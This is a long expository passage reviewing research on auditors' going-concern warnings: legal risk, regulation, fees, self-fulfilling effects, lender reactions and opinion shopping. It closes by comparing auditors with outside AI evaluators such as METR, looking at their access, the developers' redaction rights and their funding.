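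A better test compares auditors who work in the same years, under the same federal law and auditing standard, but would face different judges if sued. *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* relies on earlier evidence that investors' lawsuits are more common and more successful where Democratic presidents appointed more of the appeals court judges. For each of the 12 regional federal courts of appeals, it calculates the chance that a randomly chosen panel of three judges would have a majority of Democratic appointees. For a court with four Democratic appointees among its ten judges, the chance is one in three.

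The sample contains 17,073 company-years from financially distressed companies between 2001 and 2014. Smaller audit firms issued more first-time warnings where the courts were friendlier to investors. The Big Four's rate of first-time warnings did not change detectably, perhaps because investors were likely to sue them everywhere. For the smaller firms, moving from a court at the 25th percentile of friendliness to investors to one at the 75th raised the chance of a first warning by about 1.2 percentage points. Across the sample, 7 per cent of company-years had a first warning.

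This is good evidence that auditors respond to legal risk, because a judge's politics should have no effect on an auditor's skill. The study also controls for differences between states in unemployment, growth and voting. But the effect is modest, and the smaller firms also raised more false alarms as legal risk increased. Fear of lawsuits made them more willing to warn without clearly making them better at choosing which companies to warn about.

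### Enron and the financial crisis

In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt in an accounting scandal that soon destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The following year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. Auditors had issued going-concern opinions for about 40 per cent of the companies that went bankrupt just before Enron's collapse, and for about 70 per cent of those that went bankrupt just after it.

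In *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions*, Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005) examined 226 stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. They added 93 bankruptcies from the recovery of 1991 and 1992 because the later years of the main sample were also a recovery from recession. Auditors warned more often after Enron than before it or in 1991 and 1992. Changes in the companies could not fully explain the increase, so at least part of it came from the auditors' decisions.

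Read and Feldmann (2010), in *Auditor Conservatism after Enron*, studied 565 bankruptcies from 2000 to 2008. The share preceded by a going-concern warning jumped in 2002 and 2003, then declined to its old level, even though Sarbanes-Oxley was still in force and the PCAOB was still inspecting audit firms. Auditors who had learned to recognise failing companies in 2002 would presumably still have known how in 2006. They seem to have worried most about missing a failure while the profession was in the headlines.

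Regulators and the business press complained again during the financial crisis that auditors had given too little warning. Rickling and colleagues studied 305 distressed public companies that went bankrupt within a year of their last audit opinion. The table gives the share that auditors had warned about, with the number of bankrupt companies in brackets.

| Date of the audit opinion | All auditors | Big Four | Smaller firms |
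|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 to August 2008 | 61% (64) | 46% (28) | 72% (36) |
| September 2008 to June 2010 | 79% (121) | 73% (52) | 84% (69) |
| July 2010 to June 2012 | 66% (71) | 54% (26) | 73% (45) |
| July 2012 to May 2014 | 67% (49) | 52% (23) | 81% (26) |

The smaller firms' clients were in much worse condition, which makes those firms appear more willing to warn. Once Rickling and colleagues allowed for such differences between clients, the Big Four were slightly more likely to warn about a similar company. In their study, only the Big Four showed a detectable rise in warnings during the crisis and a later fall. *The Global Financial Crisis*, which covers bankruptcies from 2004 to 2010, reports a rise at firms of both sizes.

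The crisis is weaker evidence than Enron that auditors became more willing to issue warnings. Companies that failed during the crisis were in visibly worse shape than those that failed before it, with an average score of 56 on a measure of bankruptcy risk, compared with 16. After allowing for this and other differences, the increase in warnings across all auditors was only borderline statistically significant.

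### Auditing standards and inspections

Standard-setters can also change the rules to try to make auditors warn more often. SAS 59 required auditors to consider in every audit whether the company would survive. This should have increased their legal risk when they missed a failure, because they could no longer tell a court that nothing had required a closer look.

Raghunandan and Rama (1995) found that the share of bankrupt companies that had received a going-concern warning rose from 39 per cent before SAS 59 to 62 per cent after it. Other researchers found little change. In *The Effect of SAS No. 59* (1997), Carcello, Hermanson and Huss traced the disagreement to how studies treated the transition period, when auditors knew about the new standard but were still adjusting to it. If some auditors adopted the standard early, counting their opinions from this period as "before" makes the change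 look smaller.

Holder-Webb and Wilkins (2000), in *The Incremental Information Content of SAS No. 59 Going-Concern Opinions*, studied 217 companies that went bankrupt between 1975 and 1996. The share that had received going-concern opinions rose from 41 per cent before SAS 59 to 57 per cent after it, and leaving out the transition period did not change that finding. But the later companies were weaker. On a statistical measure of financial health, where a score below 1.20 predicts bankruptcy, their figures imply an average of about 1.2 for the companies that failed before SAS 59 and 0.3 for those that failed after it. Auditors of the later group therefore had easier cases, so the standard can't account for the whole rise.

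*A Note on Going-Concern Modified Audit Reports* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 1998) found no significant difference before and after SAS 59 in the share of newly warned companies that went bankrupt within one or two years. That share should have fallen if the standard had only persuaded auditors to warn about less risky companies, so auditors may have become better at finding trouble because the standard made them look for it. But bankruptcy is uncommon even after a warning, so a small decline would have been hard to detect.

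An inspector can penalize an auditor for missing a failure even if no investor sues. The PCAOB inspects foreign audit firms whose clients list their shares in America, but some governments have refused to allow these inspections. Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued more going-concern opinions than those it could not. Closeness to a regulator may also matter within the United States. DeFond, Francis and Hallman (2016) found that being near a regional office of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, affected the going-concern decisions of smaller audit firms but not those of the Big Four. *Once Bitten Once Shy* (2016) interprets this as an overreaction that produces more warnings than the companies' condition justifies.

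### Fees and personal ties

There is only weak evidence that auditors go easy on clients that pay more, even though losing those clients would cost them more. Geiger and Rama (2003) found that, among financially stressed manufacturers, those paying higher audit fees were more likely to receive a going-concern warning. Fees for other services, such as consulting, made no detectable difference, although American regulators had worried that such work would lead auditors to adopt the client's view. Among companies that later went bankrupt, Robinson (2008) found that auditors who earned more from tax work were more likely to have issued a warning, possibly because that work taught them more about the client.

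A client's fees may be a small share of a global audit firm's revenue but a large share of its local office's. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, therefore measured each client's size relative to the other clients of its local office. They found that the largest audit firms were, if anything, more likely to issue going-concern opinions to the clients that mattered most to the office. Lim (2016) repeated the analysis with newer data and actual fees instead of estimates, and found no difference between these clients and others.

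These results don't refute the cost rule. A large client pays more, but its failure also harms more investors and attracts bigger lawsuits. If Ca and Cb both double, the threshold Ca ÷ (Ca + Cb) doesn't change. Fees also reflect the client's condition, because a troubled company takes longer to audit and an auditor may charge extra for the risk. Geiger and Rama tried to allow for audit fees and warnings influencing each other, and still found the link between them. Overall, the research gives little support to the idea that auditors sell clean opinions to the clients who pay the most.

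Competition between audit firms should raise the cost of a false alarm, because an unhappy client can leave more easily when several firms are bidding for its business. One test is to look at auditors with no future fees at stake. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013), in *A Case Against Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation?*, found that auditors were more likely to issue going-concern opinions in the last year of an engagement. This would be strong evidence if we knew that the auditors had expected to leave. But clients often replace an auditor who warns about them, so the warning may sometimes be the reason the engagement ended. Auditors may also resign from companies they expect to fail.

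Personal ties may also make auditors lenient. Lennox (2005) found that companies whose executives had previously worked for the audit firm received clean opinions more often than other companies. Auditors may find it harder to doubt former colleagues. But these executives also know what the firm's auditors look for, and might prepare better evidence or fix problems before the audit. If so, some of the extra clean opinions would be deserved.

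### Failures that auditors could not see coming

Many companies that failed without a warning had looked fairly healthy. Among the 305 bankruptcies that Rickling and colleagues studied, 34 per cent of the companies with a warning were in default on a debt, compared with 4 per cent of those with a clean opinion. Companies with clean opinions went bankrupt on average 232 days after the opinion, compared with 162 days for those with a warning. The longer gap left more time for a lender to change its mind or a big customer to leave.

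Auditors also warn of some types of bankruptcy more often than others. *An analysis of Chapter 11 and Chapter 7 bankruptcy filings* compares American companies that filed for liquidation between 2008 and 2012 with those that filed to reorganise and carry on. The companies that liquidated were more distressed, and auditors were more likely to have warned about them. A company may choose to reorganise while it still has cash, which makes the filing harder to foresee from its accounts.

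These patterns are equally consistent with auditors who can't see a failure coming and auditors who are reluctant to warn of it. An auditor who wants to avoid upsetting clients will still warn about a company that has defaulted on its loans, because a clean opinion would be indefensible. The same auditor will hold back in borderline cases, where the companies also look healthier and last longer. Comparing the failures auditors missed with the ones they caught therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

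Statistical models offer a better test of whether the failures were foreseeable, because a model does not risk losing a client when it predicts failure. In the comparison by Hopwood, McKeown and Mutchler, the model did no better than the auditors. If auditors had often kept quiet about trouble visible in the accounts, the model should have done better than they did. But the model could not have detected cases where auditors kept quiet about trouble they knew of only from private information.

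*Are Auditors Professionally Skeptical?* (2014) suggests that auditors treat companies' own earnings forecasts with some scepticism when they make going-concern decisions. This is evidence against another possible explanation for missed failures, that auditors believe whatever managers tell them, though a sceptical auditor can still be wrong about the future.

When the pressure to warn was greatest, auditors still missed about 30 per cent of bankruptcies just after Enron and 21 per cent during the financial crisis. These figures give a rough sense of how many failures were hard to foresee, and some probably couldn't have been foreseen by auditors at all. But the 30-point rise after Enron in the share of bankruptcies they warned about came too quickly and faded too completely to be mostly a matter of skill. Auditors may not have privately recognised all of those extra companies as likely failures,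 because an auditor who warns more freely will catch more of them by chance.

### Concern about harming the client

An auditor might also hold back to protect the client's staff and owners. If lenders react to a warning by calling in their loans, the warning could destroy a company that would otherwise have survived. Auditors who believe in this self-fulfilling effect may stay silent, whether or not the belief is correct.

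Kida (1980), in *An Investigation into Auditors Continuity and Related Qualification Judgments*, asked auditors to judge whether companies had problems that threatened their survival, and whether they would qualify their opinion as a result. Auditors who recognised a problem were not always willing to report it, and their beliefs about the consequences, including harm to the client, helped to explain why. The survey separates the ability to recognise a problem from the willingness to report it more directly than any count of bankruptcies. However, auditors may find it easier to tell a researcher that they fear for a client's employees than that they fear losing their fee. They were also describing what they would do under standards that SAS 59 has since replaced.

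The cost rule as it stands can't explain this reluctance. An auditor who cared only about Ca and Cb would have less reason to fear a false alarm if the warning made failure more likely, so we have to add a cost H that the auditor attaches to the client's failure. If a warning would raise the chance of failure from p to q, the auditor warns when:

p × Cb > (1 − q) × Ca + (q − p) × H

Suppose a warning would raise Tarnbrook's chance of failing from 25 to 35 per cent, and losing the client would still cost $1 million. If a missed failure would cost the auditor $9 million, the auditor stays silent only if H is more than $16 million. If it would cost $3 million, an H of just over $1 million is enough to keep the auditor silent. Concern for the client therefore matters most when the auditor has little to fear from the courts. But H could also reflect self-interest, either partly or entirely, since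 a client that fails pays no more fees.

Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (2003), in *Going-concern judgments*, used an experiment to test separately whether auditors hold back warnings because they fear causing a failure or because they forecast poorly. People played auditors and clients in a game where the auditor told the client what opinion to expect, and the client could then switch auditors. The experimenters varied whether a warning could bring about the client's failure and, separately, how accurate the auditor's evidence was. The auditors gave fewer warnings when those warnings could be self-fulfilling. Less accurate evidence did not lead them to give more clean opinions, although the researchers' model had predicted that it would. Real auditors have reputations, colleagues and professional standards to consider, so the size of the effect may be quite different in practice.

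In a 2011 laboratory experiment, Guiral and two co-authors found that the fear of a self-fulfilling warning can also affect how auditors read the evidence. They gave auditors information about a company in different orders, framed the question as one about survival or about failure, and measured how strongly each auditor expected a warning to be self-fulfilling. Auditors with stronger expectations reacted more to reassuring evidence and gave less weight to bad news. Because the researchers did not assign these expectations at random, some other difference between the auditors might explain the result. If the expectations are responsible, reluctance to warn is hard to distinguish from inability to foresee failure, because an auditor who has talked himself into optimism sincerely thinks the company will survive.

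Experience may reduce this bias. In a later experiment with European auditors, Guiral, Rodgers and colleagues (2015, *Can expertise mitigate auditors’ unintentional biases?*) found that those with more experience of going-concern work were less afraid of causing a company to fail. Heavier penalties might do less to reduce unintentional bias than to deter deliberate silence, since an auditor who honestly expects the company to survive has no reason to think a clean opinion is risky.

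## What happens to a company after a going-concern opinion

Auditors who stay silent for fear of ruining a client assume that a warning can cause a company to fail when it would otherwise have survived. Suppose Tarnbrook's loan agreement lets the bank demand early repayment if the auditor issues a going-concern opinion. On 31 March the company has $6 million in cash and owes $14 million. It would otherwise have until 30 September to sell its warehouse and win the bank's support, but the opinion lets the bank demand repayment in April, when Tarnbrook can't pay.

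A warning can also save a company. If the loan agreement had no such clause, Tarnbrook would expect to be $3 million short in September, even after selling the warehouse. Its largest shareholder might read the auditor's report, become alarmed and put in $5 million, which would cover the gap. The warning is self-fulfilling in the first case and self-defeating in this one, and in both it changes the outcome that researchers will later use to judge it.

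### The missing comparison

The effect of a warning on a company is a difference between two chances:

effect = chance of failure if the auditor warns − chance of failure if the same company gets a clean opinion

A going-concern opinion is self-fulfilling if it makes the company more likely to fail, and self-defeating if it makes failure less likely. Nobody can observe the same company both with and without the warning, so researchers compare warned companies with unwarned ones that look similar. But the auditor may know something about the warned companies that the researchers don't.

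Suppose 200 companies have identical published accounts. Their auditors learn privately that banks want 100 of them to repay their loans, and issue going-concern opinions on those 100. Within a year, 30 of those 100 fail, and so do 5 of the others. At least three explanations fit these results.

| | Warnings do nothing | Warnings do harm | Warnings help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned companies that fail | 30% | 30% | 30% |
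| The same companies, if auditors had kept quiet | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Unwarned companies that fail | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gap the researcher sees | 25 points | 25 points | 25 points |
| True effect of a warning | 0 | +10 points | −10 points |

The researcher can't see the second row, and everything they can see is the same in all three columns. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the 25-point gap more precise.

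A warning that causes a company to fail improves the auditor's score on the usual accuracy measures, and one that saves a company lowers it. If warnings do harm, 80 of the 100 warned companies would have survived with clean opinions but only 70 do, so the number of false alarms falls from 80 to 70. If warnings help, only 60 would have survived with clean opinions, and the ten rescued companies raise the number of false alarms from 60 to 70. Hardies, Vandenhaute and Breesch (2018), in *An Analysis of Auditors' Going-Concern Reporting Accuracy in Private Firms*, point out that an auditor whose warning helps a company survive is clearly not to blame, but the statistics still count the warning as a false alarm.

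### Conflicting results from simple comparisons

American studies tend to find more failures among warned companies. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* reports that warned companies were more likely to declare bankruptcy than distressed companies without a warning, and presents this as confirmation of a self-fulfilling effect. The gap grew around the corporate scandals that led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but not during the financial crisis. This counts slightly against the self-fulfilling explanation, since a company whose bank withdrew its lending in 2008 would have struggled to find another. But many distressed companies without warnings also failed in the crisis, which would have narrowed the gap.

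Researchers can partly account for the auditor's information advantage by controlling for what other well-informed people knew. *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* does this with American data from 1992 to 2018, controlling for the number of analysts following a company, how much they disagreed, and the errors and bias in their forecasts. A going-concern opinion was still associated with a 20 to 56 per cent higher probability of bankruptcy. But analysts don't see a bank's private letters, so some of the remaining gap could come from the auditor's inside knowledge.

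In Britain, Citron and Taffler matched companies that had received going-concern warnings with similar distressed companies that had not, and found no significant difference in how many failed. Carey, Geiger and O'Connell (2008) also found no self-fulfilling effect among Australian companies that received a warning for the first time.

These negative results are evidence against a large self-fulfilling effect, unless the samples were too small to show one. If auditors have inside knowledge and use it, warned companies should fail more often than similar unwarned ones, even when the warning itself is harmless. The results could also mean that warnings prevented about as many failures as the extra ones we would expect from the auditors' inside knowledge.

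In Belgium, by contrast, two 2003 studies cited by Hardies and colleagues, one by Gaeremynck and Willekens and the other by Vanstraelen, found a self-fulfilling effect among private companies. Such companies are plausibly more vulnerable because they can't sell shares to the public and may depend on one or two banks. They also publish less about themselves, so lenders learn more from a warning. But having less information also makes it harder for researchers to find a fair comparison for a warned company, and so to measure the effect.

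### Prediction versus inducement

A randomised trial would settle whether warnings themselves cause bankruptcy, but no regulator will let auditors issue them at random. The next best thing would be an instrument, an outside influence that makes a warning more likely but has no other connection with bankruptcy. Smaller American audit firms were readier to warn where the politics of federal judges made courts friendlier to investors. This is a poor instrument because the effect on warnings was small and such courts also expose the company itself to lawsuits.

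A warning may precede bankruptcy because the auditor foresaw it or because the warning helped to cause it. The usual terms for these explanations, "prediction" and "inducement", come from *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions* (Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues, 2016). Three of those researchers later worked with two others on *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). They doubted that a valid instrumental variable exists, because companies choose their own auditors, so they calculated how large the warning's effect would be under different assumptions about how much auditors privately know.

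The study covered 20,773 American company-years from 2000 to 2014, with 1,535 warnings and 522 bankruptcies within a year of the audit report. Auditors had issued warnings for 282 of the companies that went bankrupt. About 18.4 per cent of the warned companies failed, compared with 1.2 per cent of the others, a gap of 17 percentage points. The failure rate after a warning is far higher than the 1.7 per cent in the larger American count, probably in part because the study included only companies with share prices and short-selling records, which many tiny companies lack.

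The model gives each company a hidden score, u, for whatever the auditor knows and the researcher doesn't. Bad private news means a high u, which raises the chance of a warning and the chance of bankruptcy together:

chance of a warning = Φ(g + u)

chance of bankruptcy if warned = Φ(b₁ + u)

chance of bankruptcy if not warned = Φ(b₀ + u)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms depend on public information about the company, such as its debts, cash, share price and credit rating. A machine-learning program estimates how often companies with given characteristics receive warnings and go bankrupt. The researchers then choose how widely u varies, which they cannot learn from any data, and solve for g, b₁ and b₀. The effect of a warning is the difference between the last two lines, averaged over all values of u.

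The table below illustrates σ, the spread of u, for a company whose risk of bankruptcy is 2 per cent when the auditor knows nothing special about it. The middle column shows the risk if the auditor has bad news of typical size (one standard deviation), and the last column shows the study's estimate of a warning's average effect.

| Spread of private information (σ) | Risk after typical bad news | Average effect of a warning |
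|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 10.0 points |
| 0.5 | 6% | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 15% | 0.7 points |

The estimate falls from 10 points to 0.7 as the auditor's assumed knowledge increases. The 10-point figure isn't credible, because it depends on auditors learning almost nothing from their access to a company's books, managers and lenders. The 0.7-point figure may be too low, since what auditors privately know about most companies is probably unremarkable.

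Papakostas and colleagues also tried a more realistic assumption, in which auditors have almost no private information about at least nine companies in ten but very strong information about the rest. For the company in the example, strong bad news would raise the risk from 2 to about 48 per cent. Under this assumption, a warning added 2.3 to 2.5 percentage points to the average company's risk. These figures are averages over the whole sample, including healthy companies that would hardly ever receive a warning, so the effect on the companies that received one could be quite different.

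The researchers conclude that at least some companies seem to have gone bankrupt because of a warning, and that only extreme amounts of private information could rule this out. But they had already excluded the possibility that warnings do good. In principle, a company may fail whatever the auditor writes, survive whatever the auditor writes, fail only if warned, or survive only if warned. The average effect is then:

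effect = share that fail only if warned − share that survive only if warned

Papakostas and colleagues set the last share to zero because they consider it uncontroversial that a warning never reduces the risk of bankruptcy, but Hardies and colleagues think it might. This assumption rules out negative estimates, so the average had to be positive, and its sign is not evidence of harm. When Papakostas and colleagues fitted a standard model without the restriction, it estimated that a warning reduced the risk for some companies. They dismissed those results as unreasonable, but a warning may have helped some of those companies.

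The variation in the effect across companies is better evidence of harm than the average effect. The estimated effect was largest for companies with heavy debts and, among those, for companies with a credit rating from Standard & Poor's. In the most affected group, with σ at 0.5, a warning raised the average risk of bankruptcy from about 7 to 19 per cent. We would expect this pattern if lenders and rating agencies react to warnings, and nobody had specified it in advance. However, the model assumes that auditors have the same amount of private information about every kind of company. If auditors learn more about heavily indebted companies, for example by following their talks with banks, some of the estimated effect will come from that knowledge and not from the warning.

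Even a modest effect would change the auditors' measured accuracy. If warnings added 4 percentage points to the bankruptcy risk of the 1,535 companies that received them, about 61 of the 282 correct warnings would have caused the bankruptcies they seemed to predict. Without those 61, the failure rate after a warning would drop from 18.4 to 14.4 per cent, and the share of bankruptcies that auditors missed would rise from 46 to 52 per cent. Gutierrez and colleagues found that going-concern opinions slightly improve forecasts of default, but part of that improvement could also come from the opinions' effect on lenders.

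### Share prices

If investors learn something new from a warning, the share price should fall when the company publishes it. Fleak and Wilson (1994) found that prices fell after warnings that investors would not have expected from the company's finances. Menon and Williams (2010), who studied warnings from 1995 to 2006, found that prices fell further when the auditor mentioned trouble obtaining financing.

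Investors often act before the warning appears. According to *Does the market know?*, in the 30 days before a warning, the shares of companies about to receive one did 9.98 per cent worse than those of matched distressed companies. Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, also became more active. They might have worked out from public information that a warning was likely, or somebody might have told them. Either way, the fall in the share price on the day of the warning understates how much the warning matters to investors. The fall overstates this when a company publishes the warning together with poor annual results, since the price would have fallen anyway.

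Researchers disagree more about what happens to share prices afterwards. Kausar, Taffler and Tan (2009) found that American companies' shares underperformed by about 14 per cent in the year after a first warning. If that is right, investors take months to absorb a public warning. Ogneva and Subramanyam (2007) had found no such underperformance in Australia, and reported that the American result depended on how researchers calculated expected returns.

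The choice of benchmark matters because most companies with warnings are small and unprofitable, and their shares often trade at very low prices. Suppose these shares lose 10 per cent in a year when the whole market gains 5 per cent and other small, loss-making companies lose 8 per cent. The drift is 15 points against the market but only 2 against similar companies. A drift could also persist because such shares are expensive to trade and hard to sell short, which would keep investors from profiting from it. The 14 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that investors ignore auditors.

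Price reactions also complicate the comparison between auditors and statistical models. If a model uses share prices from after the warning, those prices already reflect the auditor's opinion, so the opinion will seem to add little. Prices from the day before may still reflect investors' guesses about what the auditor will say. A fair test of what auditors know would need prices from before anyone expected a warning, and that date is hard to identify.

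### Loans

Lenders can do more damage than shareholders because they can take their money back. Papakostas and colleagues cite research by Chen, He and others (2016) showing that loan agreements often raise the interest rate automatically when the borrower receives a going-concern opinion. Hardies and colleagues cite the same research, along with an older study by Firth, as evidence that the opinion makes a company less likely to get a loan and worsens the terms of any loan it does get. Feldmann and Read (2013) found that Standard & Poor's tends to downgrade a company's credit rating after a going-concern opinion.

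The automatic clauses are unusually clear evidence of cause and effect, because they apply whatever the lender thinks of the company. But a higher interest rate alone would rarely destroy a borrower. Two extra percentage points on Tarnbrook's $14 million loan would cost $280,000 a year, less than the company loses in a month. Early repayment is much more dangerous, though a bank entitled to demand it may decide not to. If the bank expects to recover only $8 million from a bankrupt Tarnbrook, it has good reason to wait for the warehouse sale.

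Whether a company survives the warning therefore depends partly on how it bargains with its bank. A bank that has known its borrower for years may already know everything in the auditor's report. Evidence from Japan fits this. *The Real Effects of Going Concern Information on Investment Decisions* (2025) examined a 2009 reform of going-concern disclosure and found that the disclosures affected how companies invested, but that close ties to a bank and high-quality audits weakened the effect.

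Loan clauses can also make a warning correct by definition. If a study counts any breach of a loan agreement as a failure, and the agreement treats a going-concern opinion as a breach, the company counts as failed on the day the auditor signs the report. Studies that count only bankruptcies avoid this problem, but they still count a warning as correct when the bankruptcy began with the bank's response to it.

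### Changing the auditor

A company can also respond by replacing its auditor. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that clients that survive after a warning are significantly more likely than others to switch audit firms. This doesn't by itself show that they want a more lenient auditor, since a struggling company might want a cheaper one, or the old auditor might have resigned.

Opinion shopping means choosing or changing auditors to get a more favourable opinion. The obvious test is whether companies that switch auditors after an unfavourable opinion get a better one the following year. Chow and Rice (1982) found that American companies were more likely to switch after an unfavourable opinion, but that those that switched were no more likely to get a clean opinion afterwards than those that stayed. Several later studies agreed, and for years the evidence suggested that companies tried to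 shop for opinions but failed.

That comparison has the same flaw as the simple tests for a self-fulfilling effect, because the companies that switch may be the ones in the worst trouble. Switching can improve their chances of a clean opinion and still leave those chances lower than those of the companies that stayed. The comparison also misses opinion shopping by companies that stay. A client might keep its auditor because the auditor has become more lenient, perhaps after the client threatened to leave.

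The table describes 200 hypothetical companies that received warnings last year, half of which then switched auditors. For each half, it shows how many would receive another warning if they switched and how many if they stayed. The actual outcomes are in bold.

| | If they switch | If they stay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 companies that switch | **60** | 75 |
| 100 companies that stay | 65 | **50** |

Every group made the choice that got it fewer warnings. The companies received 110 warnings in all, and would have received 140 if each group had done the opposite. Simply comparing 60 warnings with 50 would wrongly suggest that switching doesn't help.

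Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, set out to estimate the two numbers that nobody can observe. Using data on British listed companies, he first modelled how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depended on a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether it had changed auditors. He then used the model to calculate two probabilities for each company:

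gain from switching = chance of an unfavourable opinion if it stays − chance if it switches

If companies shop for opinions, they should tend to switch auditors when switching would improve their chance of a favourable opinion and stay when it would reduce it. Lennox found this pattern. His estimates implied that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice, which suggests that shopping for opinions succeeded.

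The result depends on how well the model predicts opinions that no auditor gave. Lennox could allow for what was in the accounts, but not for everything that managers and auditors knew. For example, a company may switch auditors because it has private news that its finances are improving, in which case the new auditor's clean opinion could be deserved. His approach is still better than the simple comparison, which assumes that the companies that left would otherwise have had the same outcomes as those that stayed.

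Companies may obtain better opinions because the old auditor was too gloomy, so the better opinions aren't necessarily wrong. The American Accounting Association describes a later American study that provides some evidence on this. In it, Choi and others treated a decision to keep or change auditors as shopping if it was the choice more likely to avoid a going-concern opinion. Most of the distressed companies in the sample appeared to have shopped. They received fewer warnings, and their accounts contained more misstatements. We would not expect the extra misstatements if the avoided warnings had merely been too cautious.

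Opinion shopping can increase the share of failures that auditors miss without changing their false-alarm rate. Suppose auditors would warn 100 companies, each with a 20 per cent chance of failing, so that about 20 fail after a warning. Now suppose 30 of these companies, no more or less likely to fail than the rest, switch to auditors who give them clean opinions. About 14 of the 70 companies still warned will fail, so the false-alarm rate is still 80 per cent, but about 6 of the 20 failures will now come without a warning. A researcher might conclude that auditors had become worse at spotting trouble, although the original auditors would have warned all the companies that failed.

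The distortion also depends on when a company switches auditors. A study of first-time warnings will still count a company that switches after its first warning, but it may miss one that switches earlier because it expects a warning.

### Repairing the finances

The remaining response is to carry out a rescue plan. Some of the 157 companies that Nogler followed eventually returned to clean opinions, and a few may have recovered partly because of the warning. But managers who are about to run out of money already have a strong reason to act. To show that a warning was self-defeating, a researcher would need to know what the managers would have done without it, which can't be inferred from the repairs alone.

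Some of the most useful effects of a going-concern warning probably come before the auditor issues the report. In February, Tarnbrook's auditor might tell the directors that a warning is likely unless the bank confirms an extension in writing. The directors could show the bank how a published warning would affect its loan, and get the extension signed in March. If the company survives, the record contains an ordinary clean opinion followed by survival, although the auditor's private warning may have saved it.

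Private warnings also affect which companies receive public ones. Suppose auditors privately raise doubts with 100 clients, and 40 find new funding in time to avoid a going-concern opinion. The other 60 receive one. Those 60 will probably fail at a higher rate than the original 100 would have, because the companies that were easiest to rescue are no longer in the group. If one of the 40 later loses its new funding and fails, the statistics will count it as a failure the auditor missed, even though the auditor had privately raised doubts.

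## Pressure on AI evaluators and how developers respond to verdicts

The law requires a listed company to have an auditor, though the company can replace one it dislikes. AI developers mostly choose whether to let outside evaluators in, which ones to admit and what to show them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a race in the United States to become one of the industry's accepted evaluators while companies wait for the government to act. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the leading companies. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that companies' voluntary plans to report incidents were good, but that goodwill was not a sufficient basis for them.

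A developer can weaken a verdict by sharing little information. For its June evaluation of Mythos 5, METR had its own tests, background knowledge of earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR called the evaluation preliminary and wrote that a more confident one would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. An auditor with too little evidence can decline to give an opinion, which is a serious problem for a company that needs audited accounts, but Anthropic could still have released the model if METR had declined to give a verdict.

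### Who controls publication

The terms have varied between projects. The table compares five arrangements, drawing on METR's disclosures, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four developers, spring 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Each company approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
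| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment rating, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could say that it had |
| Employee-like access for METR, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
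| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions. They say they changed some wording and methodology after its comments, but none of their conclusions. In November Anthropic had narrower rights, yet it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, probably because METR had seen far more by then, including test scores for unreleased models. A review without redactions may therefore mean only that the evaluator saw little that the company wanted to keep secret.

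Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This argument is reasonable if faster AI development is itself dangerous, but outsiders can't tell how well it fits each redaction without seeing the redacted text. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

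Readers of an audit opinion are in much the same position, because the auditor's working papers are private. But a court can order the audit firm to produce those papers, and PCAOB inspectors can examine them, while METR has no comparable inspector.

Even with the redactions, METR's access let it tell the public something that only a reader of both versions of Anthropic's August report could have noticed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's early-warning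 threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress.

The access announced in October goes further, giving six METR employees Anthropic equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company itself decides whether something belongs in a category it may redact. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

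OpenAI's assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's right to request a delay could matter more for a forward-looking verdict than for a test result. After a three-month delay, half the period covered by a six-month forecast will have passed, while a test score will still be accurate.

### Money and personal ties

METR does not take payment from the developers it assesses. It says that donations fund its work and that the companies have provided access and tokens, the units of text that developers charge customers to process. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic supplied free tokens for the November assessment, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. In August, METR's *Updates* announced that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If a developer stopped working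 with METR, METR would not lose income the way an audit firm does when a client leaves.

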